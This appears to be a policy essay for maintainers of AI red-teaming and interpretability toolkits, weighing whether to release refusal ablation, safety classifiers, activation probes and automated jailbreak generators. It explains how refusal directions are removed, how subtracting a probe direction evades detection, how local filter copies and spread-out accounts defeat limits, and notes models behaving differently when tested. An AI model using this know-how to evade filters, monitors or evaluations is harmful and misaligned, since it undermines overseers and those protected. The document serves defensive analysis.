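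All the counts suggest that a few people make altered models and many more download them. A toolkit's effect on supply therefore depends less on how many people can use one-click ablation than on whether anyone makes and shares an ablated copy of a given model. One likely harmless motive for downloading is the complaint, mentioned in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), that mainstream chatbots refuse innocuous requests.

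### What stripped models will do

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to counter terrorist use of the internet, more systematically measured models' willingness to help. In a pilot, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single message without a jailbreak. The testers worded each one three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher's question.

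Two of the 27 models were stripped versions, which the testers included alongside the standard versions as a worst case. These two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across the pilot, models refused 57% of requests outright, and about a third of responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return.

Safeguards evidently have some effect, since the stripped models refused little or nothing. But they also fail often without any ablation. Changing only the stated reason from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. To judge how much ablation adds, the relevant comparison is between the stripped models' compliance rates of 89% and 100% and the 42% that a lie about purpose already achieves. Two stripped models are also a small sample, and their compliant answers may not be correct.

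Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report similar results for a much more capable model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on.

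*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures behind that range. Anthropic ran each method 50 times. Lying to the model with a cover story worked in 64% of trials, a second method that leaves the weights unchanged worked in 92%, and refusal ablation worked in all of them. Ablation therefore succeeded 36 percentage points more often than the cover story. Vonk also points out that two of the three methods are impossible with Claude through Anthropic's service, because customers don't have the necessary access. The comparison with Claude therefore reflects the access Anthropic withholds as well as how it trains its models.

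Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400. Afterwards the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5, so the price has risen with model size, though it remains trivial for an organised group. GLM-5.3 also needs data-centre hardware to run, so a laptop owner could not use a one-click tool on it. However, altered versions were online within days of its release, and anyone with the hardware could offer one as a service.

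As Vonk notes, Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells hosted models that compete with Zhipu AI's. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already reached a similar view of the model's abilities, describing GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to that point. Some of this work may not require ablation. In July 2026, CAISI found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was released with safeguards that allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

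Safeguards on open-weight models matter more as those models catch up with hosted ones. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks through most of 2025, and the gap has since narrowed to 4 to 7 months.

### What nobody knows about harm

None of these tests measures how many people have been harmed because someone removed a model's refusals. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after Zhipu AI released the model's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. This is somewhat reassuring, but a month is a short time, and investigators usually can't tell which model an attacker used.

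Evidence suggests that criminals want models without refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of 212 cases of criminal AI services, which people used to write phishing emails, build fake websites and generate attack code. The analysis identified eight underlying language models, and some of the services ran on uncensored ones. But people can make an uncensored model by further training as well as by ablation, and the sellers might have jailbroken an ordinary model if they had no uncensored one.

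Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. The count covers AI use in general, so it can't be used to determine how much models with their safeguards removed contributed. A maintainer can be confident that ablation is easy and that such models are widespread, but much less confident about any estimate of the resulting damage.

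### How much capability ablation costs

Ablation usually doesn't ruin a model, which makes altered copies more of a concern. Arditi and colleagues studied five model families, and after ablation the largest model in each scored within 1.5 points of its original on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. The exception was a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, on which these models lost between 1 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because the test covers misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Anthropic found no drop on science questions after ablating GLM-5.3.

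This evidence is limited because Arditi and colleagues consider every measure they used flawed in some way, and short test questions could miss damage that would show up over a long task. Even so, maintainers shouldn't count on lost capability to protect anyone.

### "Free tools already exist"

Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told the FT that "the genie is out of the bottle." He is largely right about models that free tools can already ablate. Another one-click function for those models would probably add no more than the 10 extra misusers in 1,000 from the invented example, and perhaps fewer, since people can also download a model that has already been ablated.

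But the existence of free tools also weakens the case for including the function. Researchers can use those tools as easily as attackers can, so building the function into a toolkit saves researchers little more than some inconvenience. A maintainer who argues that the function adds no risk because people can get it elsewhere should accept that it adds little benefit for the same reason. The added risk and benefit are then both small, and the maintainer would also have to keep the function working for every new model.

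Free substitutes are also less complete than they look. Anthropic estimated that a team that had stripped GLM-5.3 before would need only about 600 hours of computing, or $1,200, to do it again. The other $3,200 of Anthropic's bill went on working out how, and a packaged function would save the next team roughly that much, before counting the researchers' time. For the newest and largest models, which may not have an easy tool yet, a toolkit could add considerably more than 10 people in 1,000.

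Arditi and colleagues used a version of this argument in 2024. They acknowledged that their method made safeguards slightly easier to remove, but thought it did not substantially change the risk of open models, because people could already remove them by further training. That was reasonable for people who knew how to train a model. But further training required examples of harmful answers and the new method did not, which made it much easier to automate. Other people soon built tools that needed no expertise. The paper had clear scientific value and its release may well have been right, but its estimate of marginal risk did not include the software that the method made possible.

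### Withholding directions labelled "refusal"

Some toolkits include precomputed directions so that users can steer a model without first collecting data. A maintainer might leave out any direction labelled "refusal" and keep the rest. This would be a small inconvenience to researchers and would remove the most obvious shortcut to disabling a model's refusals.

Withholding the refusal direction would not protect much, because anyone with the weights can recompute it, and for a small model this takes very little computing power. Joad and colleagues found that directions for quite different kinds of refusal all acted like the same control, so the maintainer would also have to withhold the directions for incomplete questions and impossible tasks.

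Even a longer list would miss some. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, studied how models decline questions that they cannot answer reliably. They derived a direction for this behaviour from harmless data alone. It overlapped only partly with the direction for safety refusals, yet steering against it led models from three families to answer between 72% and 100% of harmful requests in the test. Removing the overlapping part weakened the effect in two of the three models but did not eliminate it.

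Lim and colleagues' main measure counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even a harmless one, so the figures overstate the danger somewhat. They still show that a direction's label is a poor guide to its effects. A filter based on labels would let this direction through, and a stricter filter would obstruct research into why models make up answers when they should admit ignorance.

Ordinary steering could also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally, for example when a product team wants its model to say "I don't know" less often. Before shipping any ready-made steering direction, a maintainer can measure how often a test model refuses harmful requests with and without it, and warn users if the rate falls. Restrictions are more useful on functions that automatically turn an ordinary model into a finished one that no longer refuses requests.

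### Defences built into the model

A developer can also make ablation harder before releasing a model. Most existing defences require slow further training, which the developer has to repeat for every new version. Muhamed and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation, Decoy Direction Optimization. It adjusts a small number of the network's units so that harmful requests also produce a strong decoy signal, at right angles to the refusal direction. Someone who tries to locate the refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests mostly finds the decoy.

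To see why this works, suppose refusal contributes 1 unit to the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the decoy contributes 10 units at right angles to it. The attacker's estimate then points almost entirely along the decoy, so removing the component in that direction removes only about 1% of the refusal signal. Muhamed and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the overlap between what the attacker removes and what controls refusal shrinks as the decoy gets stronger.

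On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the defence cut the success rate of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. The rate stayed below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. Each run took about two minutes on one graphics processor, while the trained defences needed 30 to 450 times as much compute. The side effects were modest. The Llama model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 68.1 to 66.8, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests it answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%.

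Stronger attacks did better. The free tool that the FT used succeeded 18% of the time against the defended model, compared with 88.7% against the original. The best of the trained defences cut that tool's success rate to 1.3%. An attacker who kept measuring and removing new directions reached 65% in the worst case, and no defence in that comparison kept this attacker below 58%. The persistent attacker also ended up with a worse model. After eight rounds, the model defended with decoys scored 5.82 out of 10 for conversation quality, compared with 7.89 for the unattacked original.

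Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker does not train the model further and has no copy of it from before the defence. The second assumption is false for every open-weight model already released, since anyone can download the unprotected original. The defence also did little against jailbreaks that rephrase a request persuasively, one of which still succeeded 36.3% of the time.

These defences could change the answer to the objection about free tools. If developers begin to release hardened models, a free tool that succeeds 18% of the time will no longer be an equal substitute for a function that succeeds 65% of the time. A toolkit that offered the stronger attack as a one-click function would then add a good deal of risk, even if the older tool were still free to download. Researchers will need the stronger attack to test the defences, but they can run it from evaluation code that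 reports how often the model complied and doesn't save a copy of the altered model.

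## Deciding on pretrained classifiers, probes and labelled features

Unlike refusal ablation, a pretrained detector can also help someone attack a hosted model. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) explains that the more accessible a detector is, the more easily people can get around it. The paper is about tools that identify faked video and audio, which forgers can use to improve their fakes. A detector of harmful requests has the same weakness, because an attacker can use its score to check whether a reworded request looks less dangerous.

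### Filters and judges

A filter can stop a harmful answer even when the model would have complied. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved its filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The older design checked requests and answers separately, and attackers got past it by disguising each so that neither looked harmful alone. A newer filter reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against the newer filter and 13 in 695,000 against the older design, so the newer filter's rate was roughly half.

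Someone with a copy of a filter can learn which subjects it covers, how sensitive it is and which wordings it misses. Disguising a request to get past the filter tends to make the model's answer worse, but some disguises evidently worsen it less than others. Under two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other. A private copy of the filter makes it easier to search for a disguise that preserves more of the model's accuracy.

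Red teams need a judge to score answers because a model can agree to help and then say nothing useful, which a count of refusals would miss. In Anthropic's tests, language models wrote a list of criteria for each target question and checked answers against it. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards.

An attacker with a judge can pick out the useful answers without reading them all. The judge's criteria can be more sensitive than its software, because a checklist for grading answers about a weapon partly outlines a good answer. A toolkit can ship the judge with checklists for harmless stand-in questions and reserve the dangerous ones for vetted testers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) allows public reports to include scoring methods, but recommends asking whether a disclosure "materially reduces the effort,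 expertise, or resources" that an attack requires. By that test, a judge that only recognises refusals gives an attacker little help, since anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot to do the same.

### What a probe gives away

A linear probe turns a model's activations into a single number:

score = w · h + b

The probe's score is w · h + b, where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of the same length that the probe learns in training, and b is a constant that shifts all the scores up or down. To compute w · h, the software multiplies each number in w by the matching number in h and adds up the results. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but a two-number example works the same way. If h = (2, 1), w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1.5, the score is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the probe flags anything above zero, it flags this text.

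Subtracting w from h gives new activations of (1.4, 0.2) and a score of 0.84 + 0.16 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the probe no longer flags the text. Because this w has length one, subtracting it lowers the score by exactly 1 for any text. A toolkit that ships a probe for refusal, deception or awareness of being tested therefore also gives anyone with white-box access to the model a direction in which to alter its activations.

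Probes appeal to defenders mainly because the model already computes h, so a probe adds little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while running even a small separate model takes about 8 billion. Anthropic's newest system runs a probe on all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier. In a month's trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

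In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report similar savings at Google DeepMind, which uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of short, direct attack requests, but 42% of requests that a language model had rewritten as stories. They acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Publishing a copy of the probe would make adapting easier.

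However, changing a probe's score doesn't necessarily change what the model does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, from one tuned for detection to the difference between average activations with and without the property. In every model, the best direction for steering was closer to this difference than the best direction for detection was. Arditi and colleagues had used the same kind of subtraction to find the refusal direction. *RAPTOR* (2026) describes steering that moved probe scores almost perfectly, but notes that this alone does not guarantee good output.

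*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions that strongly affect the model's later computation. These probes steer the model much better than ordinary ones and detect almost as well, with a median accuracy of 90.4% compared with 93.8%. A toolkit meant only for monitoring can therefore include the ordinary probe instead. This does little to prevent steering, though, because anyone with labelled examples can compute the simple difference. If the toolkit includes the probe's training data, users can easily get the better steering direction too.

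The risk depends on which property the tool detects. A probe for refusal adds little risk on an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights can already find a refusal direction. A probe for deception is more sensitive because auditors may rely on it to catch a model that lies. The model's developer might have a reason to defeat the probe, and could adjust the model until the probe no longer flagged it, without making the model more honest.

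Probes for awareness of being tested raise the same problem. Evaluators want them because a model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built such probes for six open-weight models from just 16 pairs of prompts. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the probe at each model's best layer identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pushing activations towards the test-like side increased how openly models wrote about being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing the other way did not reliably reduce this, but at least 93.9% of ordinary answers already scored zero.

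The experiment measured what models wrote about being tested, so it doesn't show whether steering also changes how well they behave. If it does, evaluators could use the steering direction to make their tests more realistic, but developers could also use it to hide the signs that evaluators look for. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep some probes for deception and test awareness unpublished, even if researchers share most of them.

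### Labelled features

A sparse autoencoder provides thousands of ready-made directions, and labels make them searchable. A defender can look up a concept, see when it becomes active and build a detector from a few features without training one. Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched a hosted service for this kind of work and showed how a customer could detect a jailbreak and respond by turning up the model's refusal feature. An attacker who can run the same features could look up that feature and turn it down.

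O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the defensive use on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Turning up one feature to their highest main setting raised refusals of unsafe requests in one test set from 58% to 96%. However, refusals of safe requests rose from 6% to 68%, and the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 69% to 36%. These are serious drawbacks for a safeguard. They also note that other researchers had reduced refusal in the same model to jailbreak it.

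Withholding labels protects features no better than it protects ready-made steering directions. O'Brien and colleagues found their features without labels, by checking which ones became active during a single refusal and then testing those. Measuring what each feature does would better show which ones to withhold, but this is slow for a collection of thousands. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes software that would automatically find and edit the components behind a behaviour. He acknowledges that it could help people remove safety features, and calls for access controls.

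### Practising out of sight

Suppose a hosted service has a filter that returns only "blocked" or "allowed", and suspends an account after 20 blocks. An attacker prepares variations of a forbidden request, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. The example is invented, but Leibowicz and colleagues use the same odds for a deepfake detector that is 99.9% accurate, which an adversary could expect to defeat after about 1,000 tries. On the live service, each account has about a 2% chance of success before suspension, so the attacker would need around 50 accounts. With a local copy of the filter, the attacker can make all 1,000 tries without being seen.

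The copy also gives a score each time. If rewording a request lowers its score from 0.98 to 0.91, the live service returns "blocked" for both versions, but an attacker with the copy can see that the change helped and build on it. The search may then take far fewer than 1,000 tries. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave government testers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks. These testers reported what they found, but the scores would help a hostile user in the same way.

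Suspension is a serious obstacle only if new accounts are hard to get. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats each ban as time that an attacker loses, and suggests using a separate group of testers to measure it. If opening an account takes a minute, 50 suspensions delay the attacker by less than an hour, but an attacker who has to pass a new identity check for each account may give up.

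So far the example assumes that the copy and the live filter are identical, but a published classifier may differ from the deployed one in its training data, design or the score at which it blocks. The next table keeps the limit of 20 blocks and varies the chance that an input which passes the copy also passes the live filter.

| Invented chance that an input which passes the copy also passes the live filter | Chance of success before suspension | Accounts needed on average |
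|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the copy is no help) | 2% | About 50 |
| 1% | 18% | 5 or 6 |
| 10% | 88% | 1 or 2 |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 1 |

The calculation treats each attempt as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances because similar inputs tend to fail together. Even so, a copy that matches the live filter poorly can still save an attacker most of the accounts they would otherwise need. Recent research, including a comparison of Anthropic's detectors by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that detectors with similar designs share more of their errors, but it doesn't measure how often an attack practised on a published filter defeats a deployed one.

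If an attacker gets past the filter, the model may still refuse. Anthropic listed other measures in May 2025, including offline monitoring, access controls and rapid response to new threats. Practising on a copy of the filter does little to help an attacker get past these.

### The case for open detectors

Small developers have the greatest need for published detectors. Training a traditional filter takes thousands of labelled examples, which a small company running an open-weight model is unlikely to have. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight classifiers that let a developer write a policy in ordinary language and check content against it. OpenAI had developed the approach for an internal tool.

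OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the released models with that internal tool. On a test that required the correct label under every policy at once, the larger open model succeeded in 46.3% of cases and the internal tool in 52.2%. A small developer therefore gets most of the internal tool's accuracy. The open models' labels depend on a policy that an attacker may have to guess, so the attacker gets a less exact copy of any particular service's filter. OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that the open models can be slow and expensive to run at scale.

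Publishing a detector also lets outsiders find its errors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Such errors affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, who can't easily measure the error rate of a filter they can't run.

Government testers found that Anthropic's early classifiers could also miss an attack if the text falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic fixed this after the testers reported it. UK AISI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI gave its testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The testers' success is therefore good evidence for giving outsiders access, but only weak evidence for giving it to everyone.

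A more general objection to secrecy comes from computer security, where engineers expect a good design to stay secure when everything except a key is public. A filter's weights make a poor key because every "blocked" or "allowed" result reveals a little about them, and changing them means retraining the filter. Leibowicz and colleagues respond that fraud prevention has often depended on a period of obscurity. They favour a middle course between secrecy and openness, since unshared detectors attract less research and reach fewer defenders.

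Leibowicz and colleagues are right about detectors in live use, because under the security principle designers should assume that the attacker knows the method but need not assume that the attacker also has the key. Anthropic has in effect accepted that distinction, since Cunningham and colleagues describe the design of its filters and the training of its probes in detail, but an outsider can't run the deployed system privately. Secrecy will not protect a filter for long if it fails as soon as someone reads how it works, but there is a better case for withholding the weights if it fails only after thousands of unseen attempts.

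### Release choices for detectors

If no live service relies on a detector or a similar one, attackers gain little by practising against it, so publishing it is usually the right choice. The exceptions are probes that auditors need to keep in reserve. If a service does rely on the detector, a maintainer can withhold part of it or control how people use it.

Publishing the training code without the weights lets researchers examine and improve the method. Leibowicz and colleagues expect that only well-resourced groups could then rebuild a large detector, which would exclude small defenders as well as small attackers. Withholding a probe's weights would stop hardly anyone, since Heidari and colleagues needed only 16 pairs of prompts. The restriction also fails if the original training data comes with the code, because a retrained copy may then be very close to the deployed detector. A maintainer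 could check for this by searching model-sharing sites for retrained copies and comparing their scores with the original's on the same prompts. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a narrower form of sharing, in which the company planned to pass on its approach to a nuclear-weapons classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

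A maintainer could instead publish detectors only for models that do not rely on them, but a published probe may also work on related models that do. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that, in four model families, probes trained on a base model worked about as well on two kinds of model derived from it. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes between models from different families, the probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over guessing achieved by the receiving model's own probes. A provider might also start using a detector after its publication. Maintainers can check for both problems by testing the published probe on each new model in the family and by asking providers which detectors they use.

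Offering scores through a monitored service keeps the weights private and gives the host a chance to notice attackers practising against the tool. The host can limit queries, return a verdict without a score and look for accounts that send hundreds of nearly identical texts. Leibowicz and colleagues suggest giving the strongest detectors to a few trusted groups and weaker ones, with query limits, to a wider circle. They also imagine a failure in which a government agency uses a journalist's stolen password to test its fakes, and the host locks the account after a sudden jump in traffic, when the agency already has its answer. An attacker who spread the queries over many accounts would be harder to notice, and the only sign might be similar texts from supposedly unconnected users. A monitored service also suits probes badly, because users would have to send in activations or let the host run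 the model for them.

Finally, a provider can publish one detector and keep a second one private. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how a newly deployed classifier flagged the company's own red-teamers, who had not known it was running. A second detector helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores resembled a text classifier's less than two text classifiers' scores resembled each other, and that a probe paired with a text classifier stopped more attacks than two text classifiers did. A private probe behind a public text filter is therefore likely to add more than a second text filter.

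Outsiders can't check a private detector, so it may perform worse than its owner thinks. In a deepfake-detection competition that Leibowicz and colleagues describe, the entry that did best on videos Facebook had made was about 83% accurate on them but about 57% accurate on real users' videos, where it ranked 905th. Providers can look for problems by comparing the private detector's results with the public one's. If the private detector increasingly flags requests that the public one allowed, attackers have probably learned to get past the public one. If the two almost never disagree, the private one may be adding nothing. Only the provider has these records, so a maintainer who chooses this option needs a provider willing to share its findings.

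## Deciding on automated jailbreak generation

Because jailbreak generation needs only an account, it affects hosted models more directly than ablation or classifiers do. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. A maintainer has to judge how much more such people could do with software that automates their attempts.

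### How the loop works

A jailbreak generator repeatedly proposes an input, sends it to the target and scores the answer. It uses each score to help choose the next input, and stops when an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to do this.

The component that proposes jailbreak prompts can be anything from a fixed list of old prompts to a capable language model, and this choice largely determines how powerful the toolkit is. The other components connect to the target, repeat the attempts and record the results. They are ordinary testing software, and a maintainer can release them separately.

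### What repetition does to a small chance

Suppose one attempt succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after 20 attempts, as in the earlier filter example, that chance falls to 18%. Few people would write 100 variations by hand, but software can send them unattended.

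The 1% figure is realistic for models that are a year or two old. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in attacking AI systems. On its *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, attacks on the ten most resistant models succeeded in 1.45% to 3.32% of chats. Nine of the ten faced more than 80,000 chats each.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 20 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
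|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (invented) | 2% | 10% |
| 1% (invented) | 18% | 63% |
| 1.45% (lowest of the ten) | 25% | 77% |
| 3.32% (highest of the ten) | 49% | 97% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the table's figures can be too high or too low. They are too low for a generator that learns from each failure. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on the same model, compared an attacker that refined its attempts one after another with one that made the same number of unconnected attempts. The first succeeded more often, especially when both had many tries. In a hypothetical case where the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every failure, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 33%, compared with 18% if it stays at 1%.

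On the other hand, an average doesn't show whether some requests never succeed. If a model always answers one of a hundred harmful requests and always refuses the other 99, its average is also 1%, but repeating any of those 99 requests will never get an answer.

An account limit matters a great deal in this calculation, but only if accounts are hard to replace, as with filters. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, thinks account bans are weak for now. If he is right, providers will need to recognise the same person or the same pattern of requests across accounts.

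A toolkit should therefore not help its users avoid monitoring or account limits, for example by spreading attempts over many accounts. A company testing its own chatbot does not need this help, because it can raise the limits or exempt its testers. The main legitimate use is to check whether a provider's monitoring detects distributed misuse, and the provider can arrange that test itself. Software with these functions is a different product from a tool for testing an endpoint its user controls, even if both contain the same loop. A maintainer could also mark every request the toolkit sends so that providers can recognise the traffic, much as Litvak suggested for offensive security tools. A determined user could remove the mark, but many novices would not know it was there.

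### What general models can already do

Until recently, the proposing component took specialist work to build. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested whether it still did. They instructed four ordinary reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) to jailbreak nine other models, then let them converse with these targets without further supervision. For 68 of the 70 harmful requests tested, at least one attacker obtained an answer with the highest harm rating from at least one target.

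The 97% success rate in the paper's summary overstates what a typical attacker would achieve, because it takes the best result from 36 pairings of attacker and target. The automated conversations succeeded on 63 of the 70 requests against the weakest target, which had given the most harmful kind of answer to only 3 when the researchers asked directly. They succeeded on only 2 against the strongest target.

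In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A toolkit that lets users choose the attacking model therefore becomes more powerful whenever a better model appears, even if the maintainer changes nothing.

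Models with safety training often refuse to help attack other models. Panfilov and colleagues first trained their open-weight attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they would stop refusing. An altered open-weight model can therefore help someone attack a hosted model, which makes one-click ablation somewhat riskier.

The 2026 results are stronger. Wallace and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. With a single attempt and no access to the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human testers. It did considerably better when software let it practise on the target first. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained specifically to attack, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. The target was the older GPT-5.1, and the researchers note that people may still find kinds of attack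 that GPT-Red would not.

General-purpose agents can also improve the attack software. *AutoRISE* (2026) reports that a coding agent beat the strongest existing automated method by 17 percentage points on standard targets, for $116 in model fees and without training a model. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised algorithms for attacking open-weight models, and these outperformed more than 30 published algorithms.

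None of these experiments measures harm. In 2025, Panfilov and colleagues described the real-world harm from jailbroken models as rather limited, if there was any. By August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could cite Russian cybercriminals who had used jailbreaks, but they don't say how many attacks would have failed without the jailbreaks.

### What a toolkit still adds

If a general model can run the loop from a written instruction, a basic generator in a toolkit adds little for anyone who has a willing model. For defenders, it mostly helps organise testing. In *Jailbreaker*, Gupta (2026) introduces a free tool from the security company SpecterOps and argues that the hard part of testing is keeping track of it. Trying ten requests with twenty techniques produces 200 runs. An attacker who needs one useful answer can ignore most of this record-keeping, but a tester has to know which settings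 produced each answer, whether the model would have given the same answer without the jailbreak, and whether a later fix helped.

A toolkit can still help attackers if it includes a good collection of attacks or a specially trained generator. A collection gives automated researchers a head start. The agents in *Claudini* began with a library of existing attacks, the results of earlier runs and a script for scoring new ones, so their success depended partly on other people's published work. A trained generator can do things a general model can't. On ten tasks that involved stealing simulated data, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued. Releasing a trained generator therefore adds much more risk than releasing a loop into which users plug their own model.

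How much a generator helps an attacker also depends on the target model. FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombines the components of known jailbreaks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It then estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Against the weakest of four leading models, an attack that worked in every subject cost $58. FAR.AI found no such attack for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

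That last figure is a statistical lower bound, since nobody found the jailbreak it refers to. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the accompanying technical report, bases the comparison on 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone without it would have to build a substitute, so releasing such a toolkit would save attackers that work.

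### What published toolkits include

Most well-known toolkits already include a generator of some kind, and few restrict who can use it.

| Toolkit | Attack generator | Fixed library | Limits on targets or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Yes, for single messages and whole conversations | Yes, in ready-made test scenarios | None stated |
| garak | Yes, some tests adapt to the target | Yes, among more than 190 tests | None stated |
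| HarmBench | Yes, several automated attacks | A standard set of harmful requests | None stated |
| Inspect | No, it is a general test harness | No, users supply the tests | None stated |
| Petri | Yes, a model that plays the user | Starting scenarios | None stated |
| Promptfoo | Yes, 157 generators and test sets | Some | Harmful-content generators run only on its servers, with an exception for some business customers |

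Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes scenarios that bundle attacks, data and scoring into one package, so a user can start without choosing each part. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares garak with established network-attack tools. Garak's "probes" are test prompts, unrelated to the probes that read activations. Garak keeps its logs on the user's machine, including a separate file of successful attempts.

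HarmBench is a research benchmark, and Panfilov and colleagues used its requests, its judge and three of its attacks. UK AISI created Inspect to run evaluations that users write. Inspect is the closest of these toolkits to a pure harness, though users can add a generator.

Petri tests models for bad tendencies such as deception and for cooperation with harmful requests. An "auditor" model converses with the target, and a judge scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 starting scenarios. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, and the latest version lets users adjust the auditor and the target separately. Being able to adjust them separately gives researchers more flexibility, but it also makes the toolkit easier to adapt for people who want a particular harmful answer.

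Promptfoo has the most developed restriction. Its software runs on the user's machine, but its *Data Handling and Privacy* explains that the generators for harmful content work only through the company's servers, which receive the user's email address and track consent. *Red Team Plugins* describes each generator as a trained model, so withholding these models protects more than hiding a list of prompts would. The company does not restrict targets in the same way, and according to its *Getting started*, the scanner can attack any endpoint the user's machine can reach.

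### Restrictions in software that people download

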